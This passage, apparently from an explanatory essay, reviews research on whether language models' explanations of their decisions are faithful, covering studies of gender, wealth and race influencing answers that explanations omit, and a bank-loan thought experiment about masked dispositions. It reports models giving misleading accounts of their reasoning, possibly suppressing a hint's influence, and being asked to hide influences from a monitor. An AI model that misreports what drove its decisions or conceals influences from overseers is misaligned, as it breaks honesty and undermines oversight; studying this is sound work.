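Otherwise the models usually gave a different explanation, such as wanting a variety of fields. The averages seem to include runs where the item stayed on the list, which would make disclosure look rarer than it was, especially for DeepSeek-R1. One reply described the inserted sentence as part of a private section that the user couldn't see, so the model still had access to it in at least that case.

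### Comparing causes with explanations

These studies each look for one known influence, while *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect of every concept in a question with the weight the model's explanations give it. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman 74 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it still preferred the woman 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

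For each concept, the method calculates two numbers:

causal effect = average of KL( answers after changing the concept ‖ answers before )

implied effect = share of explanations that present the concept as an influence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of answer probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across all the concepts in a question, between how much each concept affects the answer and how often explanations cite it. The score is near 1 if explanations mostly cite the concepts that affect the answer most.

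One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o gave these results:

| Concept | Causal effect | Implied effect |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The explanations always mentioned what the men were doing, which barely affected the model's decisions, and never mentioned their wealth, which affected them most. The correlation between the two columns is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because they combine information from several questions to reduce noise.

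Across 30 questions about social groups, the average score was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The uncertainty is too large to rank these models, all of which are now old. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes did not make their explanations more faithful, and sometimes made them less so.

A correlation doesn't show whether an explanation is useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help predict what a model will do next. One model decided a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer to a similar case, with and without reading the explanation:

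gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations removed between 11 and 37 percent of errors for each of the 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Raising accuracy from 80 to 85 percent, for example, removes 25 percent of errors. Explanations therefore contain information about how models decide.

But in 5 to 15 percent of cases, all the predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. It cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

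Models also differ in how much they disclose. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast discussed a race-related feature in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 did so in 6 percent. In loan decisions, Grok described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The search usually didn't measure the effects of features that a model discussed this openly, so it can't show whether such statements were true.

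### Three explanations of the gap

Suppose the bank's model writes that it ignored an applicant's race, but changing his race changes its decision. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The model cannot tell what affected its decision.
- It tries to comply but corrects by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction.
- It can tell that race affected the decision, and neither complies nor admits it.

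If models cannot tell which features affected their decisions, their explanations should be inaccurate for harmless features as well as embarrassing ones. Mayne and colleagues found roughly this. When models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education made a highly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing their sex or race made little difference. They conclude that models mostly have trouble putting their criteria into words. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* and *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* are also consistent with this. In those studies, models wrote reasoning that followed the instruction to ignore what they knew, or denied knowing a product, but their answers still reflected that knowledge.

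The thyroid experiment suggests why an influence might be hard to report. Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, and added the sex once the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7 percent of the usual effect, so sex mostly acted through the reasoning. It may have slightly biased many steps that were about something else, leaving no single step for the model to report. The model may also have used the patient's sex without saying so, for instance by applying different normal ranges to men's and women's blood tests. Fischhoff explained hindsight bias in people similarly.

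*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. But Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more helpful for predicting its behavior than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some access to their own criteria, but not enough to report every influence.

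If a model tries to comply but miscorrects, an instruction should change its decisions, but they should often miss the blinded baseline, sometimes by overshooting. Christian and Mazor found that GPT-4.1 overshot, siding against users who had asked it not to favor them. GPT-4o did something similar on the bake sale question without being instructed to ignore anything. It almost always answered "Undetermined", citing the ambiguity of the men's actions. But when Matton and colleagues removed the mention of the men's wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, even though the actions were just as ambiguous. Safety training had probably taught it to avoid judgments when a question mentions social groups, but its explanations didn't mention this.

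The results of Karvonen and Marks are harder to classify. Favoring Black and female candidates is consistent with overcorrecting for discrimination, but every prompt they tested included a text against bias, and Claude 2.0 favored the same groups without one. A model deliberately correcting for race would also probably have mentioned race in its reasoning, and none of the reasoning about the 63 résumés did.

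If a model knows about an influence and hides it, it should disclose that influence less often when doing so would look worse or when someone else will read the disclosure. The models in Hao and colleagues' study fit the first prediction, since they disclosed extreme reasons much less often than plausible ones. Activation directions associated with deception and sycophancy were also strongly active while the models gave false explanations, but this is only a correlation.

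Young found a pattern that fits the second prediction. Keywords related to the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. He suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. But a keyword can appear without the model acknowledging that the hint influenced it, and an answer to a multiple-choice question may omit the hint, along with most of the reasoning, because it is short.

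Other results suggest that concealment is not the usual explanation. In Young's study, models acknowledged the stolen answer key most often, at 79.4 percent, and the harmless claim about their own earlier answer least often, at 35.5 percent. Duzan and Stickland also told models to act on a remark and hide that they had done so. The monitor then detected the remark's influence in 62 percent of the changed choices, compared with 16 percent when the user had merely mentioned it. These models were bad at hiding an influence on request, so their silence about passing remarks probably had another cause.

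Christian and Mazor's models selectively overruled their blinded copies, but that doesn't necessarily mean they were knowingly biased. In the studies of hints and inserted reasoning, the models were never told to ignore the influence, so the results can show that a model failed to report it, but not that it disobeyed an instruction to ignore it.

All three explanations are consistent with reasoning that never mentions race, so the omission alone doesn't show deceit. A better test would be to ask the model to name everything that affected its decision, tell it that naming race carries no penalty, and compare its answers with the measured effect of race. If the model could detect the influence but had withheld it, it should now mention race mainly where race affected the decision. If it couldn't detect the influence, it would mention race rarely or regardless of its effect.

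### The packed glass

The bank couldn't tell from a report about one loan, even a true one, how the model will treat other applicants or respond to other prompts. That depends on the model's dispositions, meaning how it would behave across a range of conditions. For example, a glass that never breaks is still fragile, because it would break if someone dropped it.

Now suppose someone packs the glass in foam so that it would survive a fall. Most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers say that the packing masks the glass's disposition to break, since the glass is just as fragile once someone unpacks it. Tempering, which heats the glass and cools it quickly, makes the glass itself harder to break by changing the stresses inside it.

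An instruction to ignore race doesn't change the model's weights, so if the bank deletes the instruction, the model treats race as it did before. The protection can also fail while the instruction is still in the prompt, as happened with Gemma-4-31B when Zhang changed the layout of its role-playing prompts.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it looks more like a change in the model's disposition to use race, but it can leave much of the original mechanism in place, as Gupta and colleagues' consistency training did. The evidence for a changed disposition is stronger if the influence of race doesn't return in new formats, with new signals of race, or after unrelated retraining. Withholding race leaves the disposition as it was and only removes the information that triggers it.

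The conditions have to be reasonable. A sledgehammer will break almost any glass, so breaking under one doesn't show that a glass is fragile. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage study used very strong steering, which is closer to hitting a glass with a sledgehammer than to dropping it.

One objection is that a language model has no equivalent of the unpacked glass. A model always responds to some input, and a prompt without the instruction is just another input, no better than any other at revealing what the model is really like. The weights determine how the model responds to every possible prompt, and on this view that whole pattern of behavior is its disposition. The pattern includes both favoring one race when the prompt contains no instruction and treating both races equally when told to ignore race. Neither behavior masks the other, just as we wouldn't normally say that someone who speaks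 quietly in libraries has a masked disposition to shout.

This objection seems right about what a disposition is. If the bank knew how its model would respond to every prompt, it would learn nothing more about those responses by calling the bias masked. But the bank can test only a small share of possible prompts, and evidence about the model's internals can help it predict the rest. If the model still has a working internal path from race to the decision, the bank has more reason to expect the bias to return in an untested format. Two models could also respond identically to every prompt and still differ in how easily further training would bring the bias back. To account for that difference, the objector has to count retraining among the conditions that define a disposition.

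The distinction therefore matters most when conditions are likely to change. If a bank's software always sends the same form with the same instruction, the bank can test the model under those conditions and rely on the result until it changes the model. If loan officers write their own prompts, the bank needs evidence that the feature still doesn't affect decisions when the wording changes.
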